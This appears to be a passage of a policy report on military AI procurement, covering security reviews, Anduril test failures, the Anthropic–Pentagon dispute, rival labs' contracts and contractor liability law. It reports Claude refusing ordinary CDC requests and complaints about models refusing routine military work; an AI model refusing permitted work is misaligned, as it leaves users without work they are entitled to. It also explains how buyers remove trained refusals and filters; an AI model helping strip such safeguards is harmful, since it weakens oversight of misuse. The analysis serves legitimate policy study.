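In July 2025 the Army gave Anduril an agreement worth about $100 million to build a prototype command network for one division, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies as partners. The network gathers data from sensors, vehicles and headquarters so that commanders can see it in one place. On 5 September the Army's chief technology officer assessed the network's security in a memo, which Reuters and the trade press reported a month later.

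The memo described a lack of control over who could see what, and software that the Army had not checked. One application had 25 serious weaknesses in its code. Three others each had more than 200 weaknesses that engineers still had to assess. An enemy who got in might have stayed there unnoticed. Automated scanners produce many false alarms, so the totals may overstate the danger, but the lack of access controls was a basic fault in a system that would carry secret information.

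Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" of the programme. Palantir said the Army had found no weaknesses in Palantir's platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said the review had helped the Army sort and reduce the network's weaknesses. Outsiders cannot check these replies because the Army has not published a later assessment.

Even so, the case is fairly encouraging about formal reviews. An official who did not work for the firms examined the prototype within two months of the agreement, before soldiers depended on it, and could withhold approval. The memo covered access and security, which engineers know how to inspect. It did not assess whether AI tools on the network gave commanders good advice, and the Army has no equally established method for checking that.

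### Anduril's drones

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal and Reuters reported failures in Anduril's equipment. In a halted Navy exercise off California that May, more than a dozen drone boats stopped obeying commands and sat idle in the water, where other vessels might have hit them. Sailors warned in a report that people could die if nobody corrected the problems. In the summer a ground test damaged the engine of Fury, Anduril's uncrewed fighter jet, and in August a test of the company's Anvil interceptor started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Reuters reported that two of Anduril's Altius drones had crashed during Air Force tests in Florida.

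Anduril replied that such setbacks were typical of weapons development and did not point to underlying flaws in its technology. It described the Altius crashes as isolated cases among hundreds of tests. Fury's first flight at the end of October gives that reply some support.

Without the number of tests, a list of failures cannot show whether Anduril's products fail more often than other companies'. Firms that test early and often should have more crashes to report. The sailors' warning is the most worrying item, because it concerned both the software and how people were running the exercise, and it was also the least likely to become public. The sailors' superiors already knew, but investors and other customers learned of it only because someone showed the report to a newspaper.

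### Finding faults in the field

Many officers and company founders argue that early use in the field finds faults faster than formal tests do. An enemy changes tactics within weeks, and a test range cannot copy everything the enemy does. Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 applies this view to counter-drone weapons. Commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and officials are to give interim approvals when tests suggest a low or manageable risk. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. For a system that learns, the rule's effect will depend on whether officials treat a new version of the model as a material change.

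Several cases from the war in Ukraine support the argument. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the American Excalibur artillery shell, which steers by satellite, at first hit its targets in Ukraine about 70 per cent of the time, but that Russian jamming cut this to 6 per cent within six weeks. The shell contains no AI and had passed years of American tests. Russian jamming also defeated an early model from Skydio, a Californian company that sells AI-guided drones to police forces and businesses as well as armies. Its chief executive admitted this publicly, and the company designed its next model with Ukrainian advice. Since 2025 a Ukrainian government body, Brave1, has invited foreign firms to send weapons to the front for testing and receive reports on the results.

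Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets, the Wall Street Journal reported. The crashes in Florida became public more than a year later. Losing the security service as a user gave Anduril a stronger reason to act than a bad test report would have.

These were all failures that a drone pilot or gun crew can see. An operator can tell when a jammed drone crashes, but a drone that strikes the wrong vehicle looks like a success unless someone later inspects the wreck. Kateryna Bondar, who studies Ukraine's drone industry, reported in 2025 that AI guidance in the last stretch of flight raised the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Nobody has published matching figures for how often the guidance locks on to the wrong object. Field use can therefore push *d* close to 1 for unreliable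 drones but leave it near 0 for mistaken identity, the fault most likely to kill civilians.

Formal testers and advocates of early use want some of the same changes. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers from the start, test products repeatedly during development and keep asking users for feedback. The Pentagon fully agreed with 7 of the 13 recommendations. In their August 2026 letter, the senators complained that the Pentagon had not yet carried out any of them.

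Learning from the field also requires someone to keep records. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, which included systems that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations. This may mean only that those teams had looked harder. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems once troops were using them.

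## Disputes over limits on military use

A supplier that doubts its system can do a task safely can forbid customers from using it for that task. Arms makers rarely do this, and Lockheed Martin, for example, has no say over where its missiles are used. AI laboratories routinely restrict use in this way. They sell the same models to the public, so when the armed forces began buying, the laboratories already had rules about what customers could do.

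### How a limit reaches a military system

The most common limit is a usage policy, a list of forbidden uses that a customer accepts along with the product. If the armed forces get a model through another company's platform, that company accepts the policy. Anthropic wrote a looser policy for the Pentagon's platform suppliers than for the public. By January 2026 the looser policy allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It still barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

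A policy of this kind is only a promise, because Anthropic cannot see what military users type into Claude Gov, the version of its model for national security customers, and has no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. The Intercept recounts that Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran. Amodei said he did not know whether his company's tools had played a part. The chance of detecting a breach, *d*, is therefore close to 0 unless somebody leaks it.

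A limit written into the contract is harder for the government to disregard than one in the supplier's policy, but the government has to agree to it. The government can instead ask for a clause that permits every lawful use and overrides the supplier's policy.

Developers also train their models to refuse certain requests. A buyer can remove these refusals only if it has the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and knows how to train them further. It could do this with an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights. With Claude, it has to reword the request or ask Anthropic for a different version.

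Some suppliers add filters, separate programs that check requests and answers. The filters on the commercial version of Claude can intervene when they detect something harmful. The filter on Claude Gov only records a risk score for each request and cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

Finally, a supplier can send its own staff. Under an amendment dated 27 February 2026, OpenAI places engineers with the military to help it set up and use the system, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in each region. Engineers on site may notice misuse that a distant supplier would miss. But the published wording describes their job as helping the military, and they work only where the military allows them.

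| Limit | What it depends on | Can the military remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The buyer's promise | Yes, by negotiating it away, or by ignoring it with little risk of discovery |
| Contract clause | Agreement between the two sides | Only with the supplier's consent, but it can refuse to sign in the first place |
| Trained refusals | How the developer trained the model | Not without the weights and the skill to retrain them |
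| Filter on the military's network | Whoever runs that network | Usually yes |
| Filter on the supplier's own cloud | The supplier | Only with the supplier's consent |
| Engineers on site | Access that the buyer grants | Yes |

Trained refusals are the hardest limit for a buyer to remove, but also the least precise. In 2025, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of their requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem, but the episode later became evidence against the company in court.

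### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, with the two remaining limits in force the whole time. The limits did not seem to worry the Pentagon, which cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting and in July 2025 signed the prototype agreement worth up to $200 million.

The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft wording. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract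 for AI services.

Amodei and Michael disagreed about what Anthropic was asking for. Amodei wrote that the limits came from knowing how the models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". Michael later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. Anthropic had offered exceptions as a concession, but Michael took them to mean that an officer in the middle of an operation would need a company's permission.

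Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The two threats conflicted, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to the armed forces and the second that they could not do without it.

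Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and went further, writing that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would have stopped any military supplier from using Claude, even for routine tasks such as writing invoices.

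Agencies began to comply within hours. The General Services Administration, which runs shared purchasing for the federal government, suspended Claude on its AI service, and the government's personnel office blocked access to it. The Treasury and the State Department followed, and the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

Hegseth signed the formal label on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The armed forces kept using Claude in the meantime. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used it in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets.

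### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth based the label on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) gives agencies a similar power if "any person" might do so.

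A federal court in California heard the case under Section 3252, along with the challenge to Trump's order. Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most points. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Section 3252 was aimed at covert sabotage and did not cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms.

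The government's technical case had largely failed by then. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might switch off Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and that military officials and cloud companies test each new version before it goes into use. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Pentagon rules also require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before the department applies a label, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, had written the assessment himself.

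The US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, which heard the FASCSA case, was friendlier to the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the label. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court control over how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the same three judges upheld the label by two votes to one, a ruling that Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

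Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable and did not need to find that Anthropic meant harm. The majority thought the fear was reasonable because Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency (almost certainly the disease control centres) and because Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought FASCSA also required malicious intent.

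The two courts disagreed more about the government's motives than about Anthropic's. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority attributed the label to the refused contract term and found no connection with Amodei's public advocacy. Judge Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same record. Her reading better explains the timing, since Anthropic's limits were two years old when the government punished it, one day after Amodei's public statement. In the majority's favour, Hegseth had set the deadline before that statement.

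For now, the FASCSA label stands, and Judge Lin's permanent injunction blocks the other label and the wider measures. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

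### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day the talks with Anthropic broke down. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI says the agreement bars the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and making high-stakes automated decisions.

OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons appears weaker than the similar-looking one the Pentagon had just refused Anthropic. The contract wording that OpenAI published in its post *Our agreement with the Department of War* follows the Pentagon's principle of allowing all lawful purposes. It rules out using the model to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not forbid autonomous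 weapons. An autonomous weapon that passed the Pentagon's senior review could presumably use OpenAI's model, whereas Anthropic's limit would have ruled it out.

OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so the government cannot loosen the limits later by rewriting a directive. A few days after signing, it added clearer wording on domestic surveillance. It also relies on technical controls. The model runs only in the cloud, behind OpenAI's own filters, and cleared OpenAI staff are involved. Amodei dismissed this arrangement as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his employees. He was a competitor who had just lost the business, but he had a point, because outsiders can check little while the contract's oversight section is blacked out.

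In September 2026 The Intercept reported that, according to two of the documents released to it, the Pentagon had asked OpenAI to minimise its model's refusals of military requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon say these documents were drafts released by mistake, and that the signed contract has no such provision. Even if they are right, the drafts suggest that someone in the negotiations wanted one.

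A clause that pays a firm for a low refusal rate would give it an incentive to train its model to comply in doubtful cases, including those where refusing would have protected the soldiers who asked. This is because the buyer can count refusals in an afternoon but may take months to discover that a model gave dangerous help. Pentagon officials have a legitimate complaint about models that refuse ordinary military work, such as a question about the blast radius of a shell. They could address it by listing the tasks the model must perform and testing the model on them.

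Much less is public about the other two laboratories. The press reported in February that xAI had accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work. Google signed in April. According to press accounts, its agreement allows any lawful government purpose and states that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google cannot veto lawful operations and must adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. If those accounts are accurate, Google has accepted the two limits only as statements of intent and has given the government control of the technical safeguards.

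### What the dispute cost Anthropic and what it gained

Most of the figures for Anthropic's losses are its own forecasts. It told the court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement and about a thousand times the money committed at signing. But Anthropic was seeking an injunction, so it had good reason to make its losses look large, and the forecast includes the effect of Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, which the government later conceded had no basis in law.

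The effects observed by late March were smaller. One Anthropic partner, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, had switched to a rival's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers had written to Anthropic expressing doubt or alarm, and defence contractors had started to review their use of Claude. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic in March, but the government told the California court that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts.

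The government also argued that the company had suffered no real stigma, since its revenue and valuation had kept rising. Judge Lin gave this argument little weight because the growth came after she had suspended the measures. Anthropic announced in April that its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and that the number of customers spending more than $1 million a year had doubled to over 1,000 in less than two months. Claude also became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store at the end of February, the weekend after Trump's order.

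The timing suggests that the dispute brought in some individual subscribers. It probably explains little of the growth among business customers, which was already fast and owed much to demand for Claude as a programming tool. No published figures separate the customers who came because of the dispute from those who would have come anyway.

Some of the lasting damage may fall on other companies that build with Claude. After the appeal ruling, a contracting officer can order a firm in writing to remove Anthropic's products from its Pentagon work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that federal contractors who rely on Claude face legal risk and disruption. A firm with both military and civil contracts can in principle keep Claude for the civil ones, but it costs money to run two sets of tools and prove to an official that they never mix. Some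 firms will find it simpler to drop Claude.

### When the buyer can punish a limit

A limit on use costs the firm money, as a safety test does. Suppose a laboratory would earn $60 million in profit from a military contract if it dropped a limit, but expects the resulting misuse to cost it $100 million on average in lost civil customers, lawsuits and departing staff. If the buyer can respond to a refusal only by taking its business elsewhere, the laboratory keeps the limit and is $40 million better off than it would be without it.

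Now suppose the buyer can also label the laboratory a risk, endangering $1.5 billion of profit from other companies that work for the military. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the label takes full effect, keeping the limit costs $360 million on average, and the laboratory drops the limit. A 3 per cent chance would be enough to change its decision. But if its public stand won new customers worth $300 million in profit, the benefit of the limit would rise to $400 million and the laboratory would keep it.

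The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the label matters more than the lost contract. A laboratory can bear losing its military sales because they are a small share of the total, but the label also lets the military affect sales to other buyers. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling could let the government use FASCSA against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the government says it needs. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that their members feared the same treatment.

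The ruling may affect refusals as well as contract terms. If a model's refusal to answer a biology question counts as evidence that its maker is a security risk, a laboratory has a reason to weaken refusals in its commercial product too, in case a government office uses it. No laboratory is known to have done this.

The government's threat is also weakened by its desire for the product. In April, weeks after the label, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cyber abilities, and the press reported that the National Security Agency was starting to use it. A laboratory with the best model can expect the government to bargain, but it would be in a much weaker position if its model were easy to replace. Hegseth told Amodei in person that he had other vendors.

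Competition also makes limits less effective. Anthropic's refusal may have kept Claude out of some uses, but it did not stop the Pentagon from using AI for them, because three rivals were ready to sign. Refusing still helps protect a laboratory from liability and damage to its reputation, but preventing the use requires a law or the same refusal from its competitors.

### Who should decide

The Pentagon's best argument is that its suppliers should not have the authority to set limits on military use. Congress and the president answer to voters, and officers answer to them and to the law of war, whereas a software company's executives answer to its owners. If each supplier set its own rules, a commander using five AI products would face five sets of rules, which the companies could change at any time. He might learn only in combat that one of them forbade what he needed to do. Joel Thayer,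 a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes a version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He objects that the California judgment gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

The Pentagon also says it does not want to do either of the things that Anthropic forbids. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, who said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. This somewhat weakens the Pentagon's case against the limits, because a ban on things it will never do should not constrain it. It would reply that the boundaries are unclear. A ship's defences against a swarm of drones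 may have to fire faster than a person can approve each shot, and officers do not want to argue with a supplier about whether that is lethal autonomous warfare.

The companies' best argument for limits is that they know their models' weaknesses, having seen them fail in thousands of tests. A general-purpose model that drafts good memos may be unable to tell a combatant from a farmer carrying a shovel. Anthropic said that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. That is a claim about product safety, and it would make sense even to someone with no moral objection to such weapons. Arms makers similarly state the temperature range in which a missile works.

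A developer's knowledge of its model justifies a warning about military use more clearly than it justifies a veto. The Pentagon runs its own tests of Claude with prompts that imitate military tasks, and Anthropic sees neither the prompts nor the results in the field. A limit based on unreliability should also end once the model passes an agreed test, but neither side's public position includes such a test. It would have met the Pentagon's objection to an open-ended veto, and the Pentagon had reason to want it after Maven's mistakes in snow.

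Anthropic's argument about surveillance is different. It worried partly that Claude would collect more about Americans than its users intended, but mostly that AI allows surveillance that existing law did not foresee. For example, US agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant. For a long time, the work needed to read such records protected most people, and a language model removes that protection. This danger comes from the model working well, so its maker's technical knowledge counts for less. The company is really arguing that the law is out of date, which is a matter for Congress. But until Congress acts, "all lawful uses" would allow the surveillance that worries Anthropic.

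The Pentagon has a strong case for setting its own rules, but that does not justify the label. Anthropic had offered to help the military move to another supplier, and Judge Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to switch. The government replied that its ordinary powers would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor on products such as Palantir's. Lin answered that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded firms.

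### The proposed contract rule for civil agencies

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) tried to settle the question for the rest of the government by proposing a standard AI clause for its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts through which federal agencies buy everyday goods and services. The clause would let the government use an AI system for any lawful purpose, and would bar the system from refusing work because of its supplier's discretionary policies. It would override conflicting commercial terms. A reseller would also be responsible for the laboratory whose model it sells, even though the laboratory has no contract with the GSA.

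Other parts of the draft would strengthen safety in a different sense, by barring suppliers from training their models on government data and requiring them to report security incidents quickly. A Department of Veterans Affairs hospital might therefore get better protection for its patients' records, but the developer of its chatbot might also have had to remove a refusal it considered prudent.

The clause would make limits on use much harder to keep. A laboratory that refuses the Pentagon's terms can still sell to civil agencies, but under the clause those agencies would make the same demand. Laboratories would probably respond by making a separate government version, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. Smaller firms that cannot afford one would have to loosen the limits on their only product or leave the federal market.

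Industry groups objected to the draft's breadth and to the two weeks allowed for comment. The GSA extended the deadline to 3 April and left the clause out of that spring's update to the schedule. It does not appear to have put a final version into force by early December 2026.

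## Liability and regulation for military and civil versions

Laboratories that forbid some uses of their models do so partly to avoid lawsuits. In the United States, a supplier faces less legal risk from the military version of a product than from the civil one, because federal rules block many lawsuits over military equipment. European law treats the two versions more alike.

Suppose the maker of the navigation system sells one version to a company that delivers parcels by drone and another to the army. Both versions have the same fault, and a drone of each kind flies into somebody.

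| Version | Who can sue the maker | Who can fine it | Who can take the product out of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, civil | The injured person, under state law | Regulators, such as the Federal Aviation Administration | The same regulators |
| US, military | The injured person, unless a federal defence applies | A court, if the firm knowingly deceived the government | The armed service that owns the drones |
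| EU, civil | The injured person, under national laws based on an EU directive | National authorities, including those that enforce the AI Act | National safety authorities |
| EU, military | The injured person, largely under the same laws | No AI Act authority, if the system is only for military use | The armed force that owns the drones |

A civil regulator can act publicly and without the maker's consent, as Chinese and European regulators did when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 while Boeing was still defending the aircraft's safety. An army can ground its own drones, but as the customer it also has a reason to keep them flying.

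In the earlier illustration, a failure cost the firm $200 million. If half of that is damages, a rule that blocks lawsuits cuts *V* to $100 million. The $10 million test campaign then saves the firm $3 million on average instead of $6 million. The firm would run the campaign only if it paid less than 30 per cent of the cost, compared with 60 per cent if people could sue.

### When the government approved the design

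The main American rule comes from a lawsuit over the death of David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, in April 1983. His helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia during a training exercise. He survived the impact but drowned because the escape hatch opened outward and water pressure held it shut. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, and a jury awarded him $725,000.

By five votes to four, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988) set out what lawyers call the government contractor defence. A supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

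1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that choosing a military design means weighing safety against combat effectiveness, and that Congress had already barred suits against the government over judgements of this kind. If juries could hold suppliers liable for those judgements, suppliers would raise their prices and the government would end up paying.

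The argument about prices is right about who pays on average, but liability would still reward a firm for safety work even if the taxpayer had covered the expected cost. Once the firm has agreed a fixed price, it keeps whatever it had set aside for damages if no accident happens.

Justice William Brennan objected in his dissent that approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an officer who never noticed the defect. He also pointed out that contractors had campaigned for years for Congress to give them such a defence, without success.

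### Can a commercial AI model qualify?

The first condition is hard to meet for anything a firm sells off the shelf. The Court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number. The government has no particular interest in which way their hatches open, so the defence would not apply. It also would not normally apply to an air conditioner if the contract specified only its cooling capacity.

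In *In re* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida applied this reasoning to military earplugs. Aearo, a company that 3M later bought, made a two-ended earplug by joining its own existing design to a filter from a French-German research institute. It sent samples to an Army hearing specialist, who said they were too long to fit the Army's carrying case or to wear under a helmet. Aearo shortened them without showing the Army any drawings, and also sold a commercial version with the same features. The Army never issued a specification and later bought the earplugs on a form for commercial items. Judge M. Casey Rodgers rejected 3M's use of the defence, writing that the design "already existed" (quoted in the Star Tribune's *Judge rules against key 3M defense in earplug lawsuit*). In 2023, 3M agreed to pay about $6 billion to settle the claims.

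A language model that a laboratory trained for all its customers looks more like the earplug than Boyle's helicopter. A Maven licence does too, if the disputed feature is also in the software that Palantir sells to companies. The commercial label that lets a firm keep its costs secret can therefore weaken the firm's protection from lawsuits and raise its *V*.

A custom model has a better claim, but officials would need to have approved something more precise than an accuracy target. A contract that requires a model to find 95 per cent of tanks is much like one that specifies only an air conditioner's cooling capacity. Officials do not choose what a model learns in training, and each update replaces the model they approved.

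Even so, an AI supplier could meet the condition in at least two ways. First, officials might specify the behaviour that caused the harm. If the Pentagon ordered a laboratory to train its model to refuse less often, and the model then gave a soldier dangerous instructions, the laboratory would have a strong defence. Second, the government might keep buying a product after learning of its fault. In *Lewis v. Babcock Industries* (1993), a federal appeals court accepted that reordering replacement parts with knowledge of their fault could count as approval. A laboratory that reports the known faults of each new version before the military installs it would be well placed to make that argument. These cases concerned hardware, and judges might treat a model that changes every few months differently.

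### Candour, concealment and ignorance

The Court added the third condition because suppliers would otherwise have a reason to hide risks. Telling the government about a risk might disrupt the contract, and a supplier would not be liable for staying silent.

The earlier example of a defect found just before a production decision can test whether the condition works. On average, reporting the defect cost the navigation firm $115 million, and hiding it, with a 30 per cent chance of discovery, cost $90 million. Suppose that if the defect is discovered, it is through an accident that does $100 million of harm, and that the firm meets the first two conditions.

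| What the firm does | Expected lost profit and repairs | Expected damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the defect and reports it | $115 million | None | $115 million |
| Finds the defect and hides it | $90 million | $30 million | $120 million |
| Never looks for the defect | $90 million | None | $90 million |

Here the condition makes disclosing the defect slightly cheaper than hiding it, but only if the victim's lawyers can prove that the firm knew. If they could prove it half the time, hiding the defect would cost $105 million, so the firm would keep quiet. But the firm does best by never testing for defects, which also saves the price of the test. Brennan objected that the defence holds however obvious the defect is, "so long as the contractor missed it".

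The Court rejected a rule that an appeals court in Atlanta had used. Under that rule, a firm that took a real part in the design was protected only if it had warned the government of the risks and told it about safer designs the firm could reasonably be expected to know. The majority thought this would discourage firms from helping with design, since they would be at risk of liability unless they found every defect. That is a fair worry about a helicopter, which the Navy's own engineers can inspect. But the rejected rule would suit AI better, because a buyer is unlikely to find faults in a model if its developer has not looked for them. A buyer can get part of the same effect through a contract that requires the developer to look for faults.

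### Soldiers and war zones

Soldiers have particular reason to sue suppliers because they cannot sue their own government for injuries that arise from their service. The Supreme Court set that rule in *Feres v. United States* (1950), so injured soldiers have to rely on military benefits. When the contractor defence also applies, neither the government nor the supplier has to pay them damages.

Some lower courts had also used *Feres* to protect suppliers. The majority in *Boyle* rejected that approach because it would have shielded even the maker of a stock helicopter whenever a soldier was hurt. It would also have let civilians sue the maker of a fighter aircraft over noise from engines that the government had chosen.

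Congress barred claims against the government that arise from combat in wartime. Several appeals courts extended this protection to contractors who worked under military command, until the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the extension by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* on 22 April 2026.

In 2016, Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, stopped a man walking towards a crowd at a running race. The man, a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, set off a bomb that killed five people and permanently disabled Hencely. The Army's investigation mainly blamed Fluor. The company had let the man borrow tools he did not need for his job, which he used to build the bomb, and had not escorted him off the base as the rules required.

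Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that the bar on combat claims does not itself cover contractors, and that *Boyle* protects them only when the government directed the disputed conduct. Hencely could therefore sue under South Carolina law. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that a trial would put military decisions before a jury, including the Army's approval of a worker it knew had past links with the Taliban. He has a point about evidence, because Fluor will want to blame the Army and may demand secret documents to do so. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Refuses to Extend ‘Battlefield Preemption’ Defense* says Fluor may still argue that the government openly or tacitly approved some of what it did.

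The ruling increases the legal risk for a supplier of military AI that breaches its contract. An officer who approves a strike on Maven's advice makes a military decision, and a suit challenging that decision would probably fail. But a supplier that skipped a required test, or installed an update without the approval its contract demanded, would be in much the same position as Fluor. If a contract requires a test in snow and the supplier skips it, the Pentagon can complain, and an injured soldier may also have a case, which raises the supplier's *V*.

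The victim still has to learn of the fault and prove that it caused the injury, which will often be impossible when the system is secret or its mistakes are hard to trace.

Franklin Rosenblatt, a former Army lawyer, says in Task & Purpose's *Military contractors no longer have ‘immunity’ to lawsuits brought by troops* that the decision could lead to many suits, perhaps even class actions, in states whose laws favour victims. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicts that contractors will reconsider their prices. Congress could still reverse the result. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) lists Congress's options, which range from restoring the broad protection to ending contractors' use of the combat exception.

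Even a supplier that wins in the end may now pay more in legal fees. Two months before *Hencely*, the Court ruled unanimously in a case about GEO Group, which runs detention centres for the government. *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable* (Manfredi, 2026) explains that if a trial judge rejects a contractor's claim that it merely followed the government's directions, the contractor has to wait until the end of the case to appeal.

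### When the government pays or limits the damages

A supplier can also ask the government to take on the risk in advance. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets defence agencies grant contractors exceptional terms for the sake of national defence, including a promise to cover losses from "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks beyond what the contractor's insurance pays. The head of the department normally has to approve the promise, and the contract has to define the risk. Makers of missile propellant are typical candidates, and an AI firm would have to persuade the department that its product's risks were also unusually hazardous.

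The promise covers ordinary negligence, but not wilful misconduct or bad faith by the firm's senior managers. It therefore reduces the firm's *V* by about as much as the contractor defence would, but the taxpayer still compensates the victims. The government also has more reason to check the supplier's work because it pays for the accidents.

The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits the liability of firms that sell products to help prevent terrorism or limit its effects, whether the customer is a government or a private buyer. A stadium's weapon-detection software could qualify. If the Department of Homeland Security designates a product under the Act, the seller's liability for a terrorist attack cannot exceed the insurance the department requires it to carry. For example, if the department requires $20 million of cover and victims suffer $100 million of harm, the seller and its insurer together owe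 at most $20 million.

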